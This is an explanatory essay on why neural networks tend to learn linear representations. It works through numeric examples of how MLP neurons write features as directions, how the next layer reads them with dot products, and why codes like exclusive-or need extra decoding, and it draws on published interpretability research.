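# Why neural networks tend to learn linear representations: what a layer computes and what the next layer can read

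## Layers, features and directions

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple numerical steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and the last list gives the network's answer, such as a label for an image or a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, a little at a time so that the answers on example data improve. Nobody decides what the lists in the middle of the chain should stand for, but researchers often find that in trained networks a property of the input, such as the sentiment of a sentence, corresponds to a fixed direction. The more strongly the input has the property, the further the list moves in that direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent properties this way. Many other codes could hold the same information, which raises the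 question of why training tends to produce this one.

### What a layer computes

A neuron in a layer has one weight for each input. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products, which gives the dot product w · x. Then it adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function, often ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of all d neurons, in order, make up the activation vector h, which one can picture as an arrow in d-dimensional space.

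The nonlinearity matters because two weighted sums in a row amount to a single weighted sum, so without it a deep network could compute nothing that one layer could not. A very small layer shows the difference. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁, x₂ | h | Exactly one input on | Both inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
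| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |

No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ gives the "exactly one" column. Both weights would have to be 1 for each input alone to give 1, but then the two together would give 2, and the column needs 0. A weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ does give the column, with weight 1 on h₁ and −2 on h₂.

Current language models use an architecture called the transformer. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on one token at a time. Both compute something from the stream and add the result back to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier attention modules and MLP blocks have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,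 Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for this sum. It leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector, since for a given input most of that step can be absorbed into the neighbouring linear maps. The MLP block itself is a linear map into a much wider space, followed by a nonlinearity and a linear map back.

Directions are more general than neurons, since a single neuron is a direction that lies along an axis. Inside the MLP block, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives the individual axes of the space a special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "privileged basis" for spaces with special axes. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same network. Nothing in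 the residual stream therefore ties a property to any one entry of the vector.

### What counts as a feature

A feature is the property that a direction stands for, and z is its value for a given input. For "this text is a question", z might be 0 or 1, while for "this text is positive" it might take any value in a range. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function from texts to numbers. Under that definition, a feature exists whether or not any network represents it, so we can ask whether a particular network does.

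Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean a geometric structure in the activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. They are naming the storage, whereas Garg and colleagues use the word for the thing stored.

Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions of "feature" and were happy with none. If any function of the input counts, then "cat" and "car" are features, but so is "cat plus car", which looks more like a mixture. If only properties that humans can understand count, the definition excludes any property that a protein-folding network might have found but chemists have not named. They settled provisionally on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Eight months later, the interpretability team at the same company, Anthropic, wrote in *Circuits Updates —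 May 2023* (2023) that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is". Even easy examples are hard to classify. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" should then also be a feature.

Whether a layer's code is linear depends on which quantities count as features. Suppose a layer outputs the pair (z, z²), with z anywhere between 0 and 1. The activation vector traces a curve as z grows, so z does not have a direction of its own. But if z² counts as a second feature, the code is linear, because the activation vector is z times (1, 0) plus z² times (0, 1). If the entries of h themselves count as the features, every network satisfies the linear representation hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore has content only when the list of features is chosen independently of the activations it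 is supposed to describe.

### Representing a feature and reading it

With a list of m features fixed, linear representation is the claim that the activation vector is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Each a is a feature's representation vector. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix A, the formula shortens to h = Az. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives nearly the same formula, in which a hidden state is a sum of concept vectors, and says that people often invoke the hypothesis without writing a formula.

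The layer in the table fits the formula exactly. "Exactly one on" has the representation vector (1, 0), "both on" has (2, 1), and together they account for every value of h. Both features are nonlinear functions of the inputs, as features usually are, though the word "linear" misleads many newcomers about this. Computing a feature's value z, such as whether an image contains a dog, may take many layers of nonlinear computation. Only the last step, from the features' values to the activation vector, has to be linear.

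Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, later found its definition of linear representation confusing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he wrote that it combined two ideas: that each feature occupies a single dimension, and that features behave additively. He considered additivity more fundamental. It requires that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature has a longer vector, and a feature spread over several dimensions can meet both requirements. The distinction matters for features such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

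Linear accessibility is a separate claim, about getting the value back out. A feature is linearly accessible if there is a reading vector b such that

|b · h − z| < ε

for every input in some stated set, where ε is the error one is willing to accept. (Papers, including that of Garg and colleagues, also call b a probe vector.) In the table, "exactly one on" has the reading vector (1, −2) and "both on" has (0, 1), and both recover their features without error.

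Notice that these differ from the representation vectors. The reason is visible once one expands the dot product:

b · h = z₁(b · a₁) + z₂(b · a₂) + …

To return z₁, the reading vector must have a dot product of 1 with a₁ and 0 with every other representation vector. This means it must be perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors need not be perpendicular to each other. For example, features represented by (1, 0) and (2, 1) can both be read exactly, although the vectors are about 27 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues make the same point with a pair of features for "cat" and "happy".

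They also show that representation and accessibility are not equivalent, although writers including Elhage and colleagues had often treated them as if they were. Suppose a layer has a single neuron and two features that are each 0 or 1, and let h = z₁ + 2z₂. This is a linear representation, with "vectors" 1 and 2. The four combinations of features give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so no information is lost. But multiplying h by a fixed number b cannot recover z₁. The best choice, b = 1/3, is still off by 2/3 in the worst case, which is worse than guessing one half every time. Recovering z₁ takes a nonlinear computation. A feature can also be linearly accessible without being linearly represented. In the curved code (z, z²), the reading vector (1, 0) returns z perfectly, but the activation vector cannot be written as h = Az in terms of z alone.

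If a feature has a representation vector, a researcher can add more of that vector to the activations and expect the model to behave as if the feature were stronger. The next layer can use a feature directly if it has a reading vector, because a neuron first computes a dot product. The architectural explanation of linear codes relies much more on this accessibility than on the formula h = Az.

### More features than dimensions

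The one-neuron layer above stores two features in one dimension. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The drawback of superposition is interference, the error that other active features add to the reading of one feature.

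Elhage and colleagues produced superposition deliberately, by training tiny ReLU networks to squeeze five features into two numbers and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their representation vectors as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if they have length 1, a fully active feature produces a false reading of about 0.31 on its neighbour. If features rarely occur together this happens seldom, and a ReLU with a negative bias can cut small false readings to zero. (Garg and colleagues proved that the number of features a layer can hold in linearly readable form may also grow exponentially with d, provided few are active at once.)

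Large language models may do the same, but this is less certain. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, as superposition would predict, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise without superposition. They still consider superposition in these models a hypothesis.

To test whether a feature is linearly accessible in a trained network, researchers fit a linear probe. They collect activation vectors for inputs whose feature values they know, find the vector b (usually with a constant added) that best predicts those values, and test it on new inputs. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio did this with vision networks in 2016 and, as Garg and colleagues recount, found that features were easier to extract from deeper layers. A good probe is direct evidence that the feature is linearly accessible on the inputs tested, but finding out whether the network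 uses the feature requires an intervention.

### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The idea grew out of work on word vectors, lists of numbers that a small network learns for each word as it is trained to predict nearby words. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closest to the vector for "Queen", and they designed models to preserve such regularities. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) added that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". If adding the same offset to each country's vector leads to its capital's vector, the relation between country and capital is a direction in the vector space.

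The arithmetic was less reliable than the famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in machine learning. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to use linear codes because linear functions make up most of a network's computation. A neuron that matches a pattern gives a larger output the better the match, which is already a linear code for the result, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. Elhage and colleagues also suggested that storing features as directions may help a network generalise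 beyond the examples it has seen. They thought nonlinear codes were possible but "generally inefficient", a judgement they presented as an intuition without a proof.

Smith distinguished two forms of the hypothesis. The weak form says that some or many of the features a network uses have directions, and the strong form says that all or the vast majority do. Smith thought the evidence for the weak form was considerable but the strong form was much more speculative, since finding any number of linear features would not rule out other kinds. The strong form, taken literally, now has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues complain that a defender of the weak form can always reply that a nonlinear feature was not one of the "some". They want every claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems right. This makes it more useful to ask why a given feature gets a direction in a given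 layer than to ask whether the hypothesis is true.

The architectural explanation for why networks learn linear representations is unproven. Lee and colleagues list the idea that networks favour codes from which they can retrieve information with little computation, and call it "largely speculative". Another possible explanation is the training objective. A language model scores each possible next word by a dot product with its final activation vector, and there are proofs that training on those scores promotes linear structure. However, the proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear codes in the middle of the network. The training data may also explain linearity. Relations such as country and capital are linear when the training text often mentions the pair together, and tend not to be when it rarely does, though so far this is only a correlation.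 *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves the training process exactly for simple linear networks and finds that the geometry of the data and targets, the depth of the network and the scale of its initial weights all affect how consistent the directions become.

If the architecture is responsible for linear representations, networks built from dot products should represent features as directions under a wide range of objectives and datasets. If the data or the objective is responsible, the same architecture should produce directions in some training runs and other codes in others. These explanations could both be partly right, with the architecture making directions easy to use and the data determining which features get one.

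## Why a pattern-matching neuron writes its answer as a direction

The architectural explanation begins with a single neuron. As Elhage and colleagues see it, a neuron produces a linear code simply by comparing its input x with a template, which is its set of input weights w. The output is

ReLU(w · x + b)

where w · x measures the match. With a negative bias b, the output is zero until the match exceeds −b, and from there it rises with the match. The neuron also has output weights, one for each entry of the vector it contributes to, and it multiplies all of them by its output.

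### One neuron and three inputs

In this example, the template is w = (0.6, 0.8), the bias is b = −0.5 and the output weights are (2, 0, −1). The template and the three inputs in the table all have length 1, so each match is the cosine of the angle between the template and the input.

| Input x | Angle to template | Match w · x | Neuron's output | Vector written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0° | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0, −0.5) |
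| (1, 0) | 53° | 0.6 | 0.1 | (0.2, 0, −0.1) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 90° | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The three written vectors lie on one line. The input determines where on the line the vector falls, but it can't change the line's direction, because the neuron multiplies all its output weights by the same number. If we take the neuron's output as the value z of a feature, then (2, 0, −1) is that feature's representation vector. Training sets the template and the output weights, but the neuron's structure makes the code linear whatever their values.

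The dot product is a good measure of similarity only when the inputs have about the same length. The input (2, 0) is 53 degrees away from the template, but its dot product with the template is 1.2 and the neuron outputs 0.7, which is higher than the output for the perfect match in the table. Transformers mostly avoid this problem by rescaling the vector before the MLP block reads it.

### Many neurons writing into one vector

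In a transformer's MLP block, the first linear map holds the templates of all the neurons and the second holds their output weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the block's output as

y = ReLU(x · k₁)v₁ + ReLU(x · k₂)v₂ + …

plus biases. They call each template k a key and each output vector v a value. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes the same division of labour: the key measures how well the input matches a learned pattern, and the value specifies what goes into the residual stream. One can therefore split a block's update to the stream into one small update per neuron, as *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) does.

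Suppose the neuron from the table has a neighbour with output weights (0, 1, 1). For the input (0.6, 0.8), the neighbour's output is 0.6, so it writes (0, 0.6, 0.6), and the two neurons together write (1, 0.6, 0.1). Their contributions nearly cancel in the last entry, but each neuron still writes along its own line, and both outputs are easy to recover from the first two entries.

Recovery is harder in a real model. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be linearly independent. Many neurons are also active together. In the 16-layer language model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the word that scored highest in the layer's combined output did not score highest in any single neuron's output vector,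 so a sum of simple contributions can be quite different from each of them.

A vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream also stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Some neurons do seem to remove directions from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 language models. In the early-middle layers, many neurons add more of the direction they detect, while neurons in the later layers tend to subtract it.

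*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, argues that the stream's additivity establishes very little. The blocks' contributions add up, but each is a nonlinear function of the stream before it, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that adding a vector at one layer will cause a predictable change ten layers later. This seems right, and it means the template argument applies only when a neuron writes to the stream.

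Another objection in the note is that normalisation disrupts even the write, because it rescales a block's output by an amount that depends on all the neurons. This applies only to models that normalise the block's output, and GPT-2, for example, does not. In models that do, the rescaling divides every neuron's contribution by the same number, so each neuron keeps a fixed direction, although how far it moves the stream depends partly on the other neurons.

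### Counting the linear operations

To check the remark by Elhage and colleagues that most of a network's computation is linear, we can count the operations in an MLP block. Suppose the residual stream has d = 4,096 dimensions and the block has 4d = 16,384 neurons. Each neuron needs d multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) to compute its match and another d to write its output vector, so the block needs 8d², or about 134 million, per token. It evaluates the nonlinearity once per neuron, or 16,384 times per token, so there are 8,192 multiply-adds for every evaluation.

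Measurements on a whole transformer layer support this. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) profiled the training of BERT, an early transformer language model, and found that matrix products made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The other operations took up the rest because they spend so long moving data in and out of memory.

The count is weak evidence in any case, because two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one. Without its nonlinearity, the block could be replaced by a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which needs only d² multiply-adds, about 17 million. So seven eighths of the block's linear arithmetic is useful only because of the 16,384 nonlinear evaluations.

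Blocks with identical operation counts can also behave very differently. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fitted the best single linear map to every MLP block of three small language models. In GPT-2, the linear map explained 99.6% of the variance in the third block's output and 22% in the ninth's. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced blocks with linear maps, one at a time, and measured the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose by 0.4% to 3.7%, depending on the block. Replacing the first block of Pythia-2.8B raised it by 513%.

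The template argument does not need the count. It needs a linear map immediately after the nonlinearity, so that each neuron's output multiplies a fixed vector. This would be just as true if the nonlinearities took up half the arithmetic. (The linear map before the nonlinearity matters for how the next layer reads the stream.)

### Thresholds, saturation and gates

The direction a neuron writes in is exact, but the amount it writes is not proportional to the match. The first two inputs in the table match the template by 1 and 0.6, a ratio of 5 to 3, but the neuron writes its output vector in a ratio of 5 to 1. Below a match of 0.5 it writes nothing, so an input perpendicular to the template and one pointing the opposite way produce the same output.

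Whether this matters depends on the feature. If z is how positive a review is, a threshold erases the differences among mildly positive and negative reviews, so the written vector is not proportional to z over the full range. If z is whether the text is in French, discarding weak matches probably makes the code better.

Some nonlinearities also flatten out at the top, which is called saturation. The sigmoid function, common in older networks, turns a pre-activation of 4 into 0.982 and one of 8 into 0.9997, so a doubling adds less than 2% to what the neuron writes. A saturating neuron is close to a yes-or-no switch. It suits a feature with two values and is a poor gauge of degree. (The distortion has a measurable effect on directions too: *How are linear representations learned?* proves for certain wide networks that concept alignment is weaker after the nonlinearity than before it.)

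Most recent language models depart further from the simple template. Their neurons are gated, which means that each has two sets of input weights and multiplies the two matches together. Gerstner and Schütze give the output of one common type as

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative numbers. Suppose the first match is 2 and the second is 3. The output is then about 5.3. If the second match is −3 instead, the output is −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector where it would otherwise have added it. Doubling the input doubles both matches and more than quadruples the output.

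So a gated neuron still writes along a single line, but its position on that line no longer measures similarity to one template. When the neuron activates strongly, it again approximately matches a template, with a different template for each sign of its output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that large positive outputs are selective for the sum of the neuron's two input weight vectors and large negative outputs for their difference. The paper therefore counts each gated neuron as two features that write in opposite directions.

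### What a single neuron detects

By the template argument, any neuron's output has a representation vector, whatever that output measures. On its own, this is close to a tautology, because it is also true of a network with random weights. The argument explains why sentiment has a direction only if some neuron's output tracks sentiment.

Geva and colleagues looked for such neurons by sampling 160 at random and collecting the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then searched the texts for patterns and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron responded to text about television shows, for instance, and another to text ending in a time range. However, they found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and the top 25 texts don't show what a neuron does when it is moderately active.

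Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked moderate activations, comparing neurons with the features of transcoders, which researchers train to replace MLP blocks while keeping only a few units active at a time. On a test of how distinctive a unit's activating texts are, the neurons did about as well as the transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A neuron's direction may therefore have a clear meaning only when the neuron is very active.

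Single neurons do worse on narrow features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best predicted the phrase, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The transcoder feature fired on the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. If the models represent these phrases at all, they must generally use combinations of neurons. In a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, the neuron fired on the intended phrase in 20.1% of cases, so more neurons may help.

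Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), however, found that individual neurons and sparse autoencoders had similar overall scores on eight standard tests, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. Sparse autoencoders are tools trained to split activations into interpretable features. But one of the tests, which measures whether a few units can predict a given property, is easy to pass. Neurons in the trained Gemma-2-2B scored 0.83 on it, while an untrained network with random weights scored 0.80, so a neuron can evidently predict a property fairly well without having learned to detect it.

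### When several neurons share a value

Several neurons can together represent a feature as a single direction. Suppose two neurons respond in proportion to z, with outputs 2z and 3z, and have output weight vectors v₁ and v₂. Their combined contribution is 2zv₁ + 3zv₂, which equals z times the fixed vector 2v₁ + 3v₂. The same holds for any number of neurons whose outputs are proportional to z.

In language models, small groups of neurons can work together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes its verb agree with its subject. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel et al., 2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing all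 six changed the model's predictions drastically. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the six plus four that are active on many kinds of text, left the predictions almost intact. Removing any one of the six made little difference, so they seem to promote the same answer redundantly.

It is unclear how typical this is. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found could account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts. The other prompts may depend on much larger sets of neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

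The proportionality breaks down when neurons respond to different ranges of the same value. Let z run from 0 to 1, and take two neurons:

- The first has output ReLU(z) and output weights (1, 0).
- The second has output ReLU(z − 0.5) and output weights (−1, 1).

As z rises to 0.5, only the first neuron is active, and the written vector moves right from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0). Then the second neuron switches on, and the vector moves up to (0.5, 0.5). Each neuron writes along its own line, consistent with the template argument, but the vector's path has a right angle, so z has no representation vector. z is still linearly accessible, because the dot product with the reading vector (1, 1) equals z everywhere on the path.

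A layer can also write the same vector for different values of z. If the second neuron's output weights are (−2, 0) instead, the written vector moves right to (0.5, 0) as z increases and then returns to where it started. The values 0.25 and 0.75 now both produce (0.25, 0), so no later computation can tell them apart from this output alone. With more neurons, each adding a bend at its own threshold, a layer can approximate any continuous curve. Writing along fixed directions therefore doesn't by itself rule out a nonlinear code for z.

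Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B may be a real example. According to Shilov and colleagues, Feucht and others identified 28 neurons in one layer that carry out addition, including in questions about months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into groups associated with waves of different periods. A wave rises and falls as the number grows, so you can't determine the number's size from the wave's height alone.

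## Why the next layer can read a direction in one step

A layer may be able to write a nonlinear code, but the code is of little use unless later layers can read it. Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking one dot product with the activation vector, and its output depends only on that number. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected that a neuron could read a direction in one step, but that reading a nonlinear code would take more.

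### Selecting one feature

If the code is linear and a neuron in the next layer has weights w and bias c, the expansion from the first section gives its pre-activation:

w · h + c = z₁(w · a₁) + z₂(w · a₂) + … + c

Each w · a is a fixed number, so it acts as the neuron's weight on that feature. The feature excites the neuron if this weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Raising z₁ by 1 always changes the pre-activation by w · a₁, regardless of the other features' values.

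A neuron that should respond only to z₁ needs weights along a reading vector for z₁. This vector doesn't have to lie along an axis, because the neuron already multiplies every entry of h by a weight.

### Directions that overlap

As the first section showed, a layer can read features exactly even if their representation vectors aren't perpendicular. To see what happens as one feature grows, we can use the representation vectors a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, and the reading vectors b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25).

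| z₁, z₂ | h | b₁ · h | b₂ · h | a₁ · h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | (3.8, 2.4) | 2 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2, 6 | (5.6, 4.8) | 2 | 6 | 5.6 |

In the middle row, b₁ · h is 3.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 2, and b₂ · h is 1.25 × 2.4 = 3. The reading of z₁ stays at 2 as z₂ grows because b₁ is perpendicular to a₂. Likewise, b₂ is perpendicular to a₁. If a neuron used a₁ itself as its weights, its reading would rise by 0.6 for every unit of z₂, as the last column shows.

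The table shows that a linear reading of a feature can be perfect even when the feature's representation vector is not perpendicular to all the others. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), a paper about how networks lose old skills as they learn new ones, says the vector must be perpendicular. That would be right if a neuron had to use a feature's representation vector as its reading vector. It is also nearly right if all the vectors must be short. Garg and colleagues prove that when no representation or reading vector is longer than 1 and the readings are almost exact, different features must have almost perpendicular representation vectors. Both reading vectors in the example have length 1.25, so this result does not apply to them.

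Longer reading vectors make readings more sensitive to noise. For two representation vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the reading vectors have length 1/sin θ, which is 1.25 at 53 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees. A disturbance of size 0.1 in the activation vector can change a reading by up to 0.125 at 53 degrees and 0.58 at 10 degrees. The next layer can read every feature exactly only if the representation vectors are linearly independent, so a layer with d dimensions allows this for at most d features. With more features, some interfere with each other.

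The reading weights must also match the earlier layer's current representation vectors. Suppose further training turns a₂ to (0.8, 0.6) and leaves the next layer as it was. The feature values 2 and 3 now give h = (4.4, 1.8), from which the old reading vectors return 3.05 and 2.25. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment. The new reading vectors (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) would again return 2 and 3, so no information has been lost, but the next layer has to learn them. In the simple linear model that Masip and colleagues analyse, gradient descent moves the reading vector for a task and the representation vectors of active features towards each other at the same time.

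Normalisation complicates the claim that a reading doesn't depend on the other features. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each block reads it, and the scale depends on the whole vector. If we divide h by its length, the reading of z₁ is 0.45 in the middle row of the table and 0.27 in the bottom row, although z₁ is 2 in both. Rescaling doesn't change the sign of the reading or its ratio to the reading of z₂. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, one feature usually contributes little to the length, so any single feature probably affects the other readings much less than it does here.

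A neuron can also read several features at once. The weights 2b₁ − b₂ = (2, −2.75) give 2z₁ − z₂, which is 1 for the values in the middle row. Most neurons may have to work like this, at least if a layer stores many more features than it has dimensions. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer has only one reading vector per neuron, so it can't extract every feature separately.

### A feature that no single neuron can read

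Suppose a layer outputs two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each 0 or 1, and the feature z is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The coordinates fully determine z, but a neuron in the next layer can't use h₁ consistently. Raising h₁ from 0 to 1 turns the feature on if h₂ is 0 and off if h₂ is 1, so a positive weight on h₁ is wrong when h₂ is 1, and a negative weight is wrong when h₂ is 0.

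The table in the first section showed that no weighted sum equals the exclusive-or. But a neuron also has a bias and a threshold, and it only needs to be active when z is 1 and inactive when z is 0. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, about an early kind of neural network, made the limits of such neurons famous. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, describes exclusive-or as the simplest Boolean function (one with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output) that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute.

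The proof needs only four inequalities. If the neuron has weights w₁ and w₂ and bias c, and is active when its pre-activation is above zero, it must satisfy all of these:

| h₁, h₂ | z | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | c ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + c > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + c > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, so no such neuron exists. Changing the threshold would not help, because that is equivalent to changing the bias. Changing the nonlinearity would not help either, as long as the output never falls as the pre-activation rises. Garg and colleagues observe, in a more general setting, that if the output of a neuron with such a nonlinearity separates the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, its pre-activation already does.

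How bad the failure is depends on the data. A neuron that is active whenever at least one coordinate is 1 gets three of the four cases right and fails only when both are 1. If each coordinate is 1 on only 10% of inputs, independently of the other, both are 1 on just 1% of inputs. The neuron is then right 99% of the time, which may well be accurate enough for the network's task.

To read the feature exactly, a network can compute

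z = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2 × ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

These are the two neurons from the first section. They send both inputs with z = 1 to the same point, and a straight line can separate that point from the other two. *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same course, describes this as the general purpose of hidden layers, which move the inputs into new coordinates where a linear reading works.

The decoder costs two neurons and one layer. If layer 5 receives z as a direction, any neuron in layer 5 can use it. If layer 5 receives the exclusive-or code, it has to do the decoding, and the first neuron that can use z as a direction is in layer 6. Two neurons are about 0.01% of a block with 16,384, which is almost nothing. A layer is more expensive, because even a large language model has only some tens of them. (The network also has to find the decoder in training. *Breaking Through* recounts that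 in 1969 one could design a two-layer network for exclusive-or by hand, but no broadly effective method existed for training one. Current methods can learn small cases like this.)

The proof does not apply to the gated neurons in most recent language models, because they multiply two dot products together. A neuron that computes Swish(h₁ − h₂) × (h₁ − h₂) outputs 0 when the coordinates are equal, about 0.73 for (1, 0) and about 0.27 for (0, 1), so it is active exactly when z is 1. Adding a second neuron with both signs reversed makes the total exactly 1 whenever z is 1. Gated neurons can therefore respond to this particular nonlinear code in one step, and the code would cause less difficulty in a current model than the four inequalities imply.

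### How attention heads read

Attention modules also read the residual stream through linear maps. Each module has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key scores how much the first should attend to the second. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix maps the result back into the stream.

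Every entry of a query, key or value is a dot product with the token's vector, so each row of the query, key and value matrices is a reading vector. If we hold the attention weights fixed, everything the head copies is a linear function of the vectors it reads. We can then multiply the value and output matrices to get a single map from the stream at one token to the stream at another, as Anthropic did in its July 2024 notes. Anthropic's May 2023 notes discuss evidence that such a map can also transform the information it moves, reading in a country and writing out its capital. This requires a linear relation between the country's vector and the capital's.

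Attention scores are different because they contain products. Suppose a head's query reads z₁ from the current token and its key reads z₂ from earlier tokens, so that the score is z₁z₂. If z₁ is 2, an earlier token with z₂ = 3 scores 6 and one with z₂ = 0 scores 0. If these are the only two tokens, the head puts 99.8% of its attention on the first. If z₁ is 0, both score 0 and the head divides its attention evenly. The effect of z₂ thus depends on z₁, which a single dot product with the activation vector could not achieve.

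The same mechanism can decode an exclusive-or. If the query is 4(2h₁ − 1) and the key is 1 − 2h₂, the score is 4 when the coordinates differ and −4 when they are equal. If the only other token the head can attend to always scores 0, the head puts about 98% of its attention on the token with that key when the coordinates differ and about 2% when they are equal. If that token's value is 1 and the other's is 0, the head outputs approximately z. The two coordinates can belong to the same token, since a token can attend to itself.

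So attention can use some nonlinear codes in one layer, even though all its inputs pass through linear maps. But decoding many features this way would be inefficient. A layer usually has dozens of heads, compared with thousands of neurons, and each head applies one set of attention weights to everything it copies for a given token. A head that uses its weights to decode an exclusive-or can't also set them for another purpose.

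### Decoding once for many readers

A network can decode a nonlinearly coded feature once and share the result. In the exclusive-or example, the two decoding neurons can write z back into the residual stream along a direction, and every later neuron and attention head can then read it there with a dot product. If 1,000 neurons use the feature, a shared decoder takes two neurons instead of the 2,000 that separate decoders would take.

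This greatly weakens the efficiency argument. For a code like exclusive-or, a linear representation saves two neurons per feature and one layer of delay, however many readers there are. A layer can decode many features in parallel, so the delay stays at one layer, but each feature needs its own two neurons. Decoding 8,192 features this way would use all 16,384 neurons in the block from the previous section.

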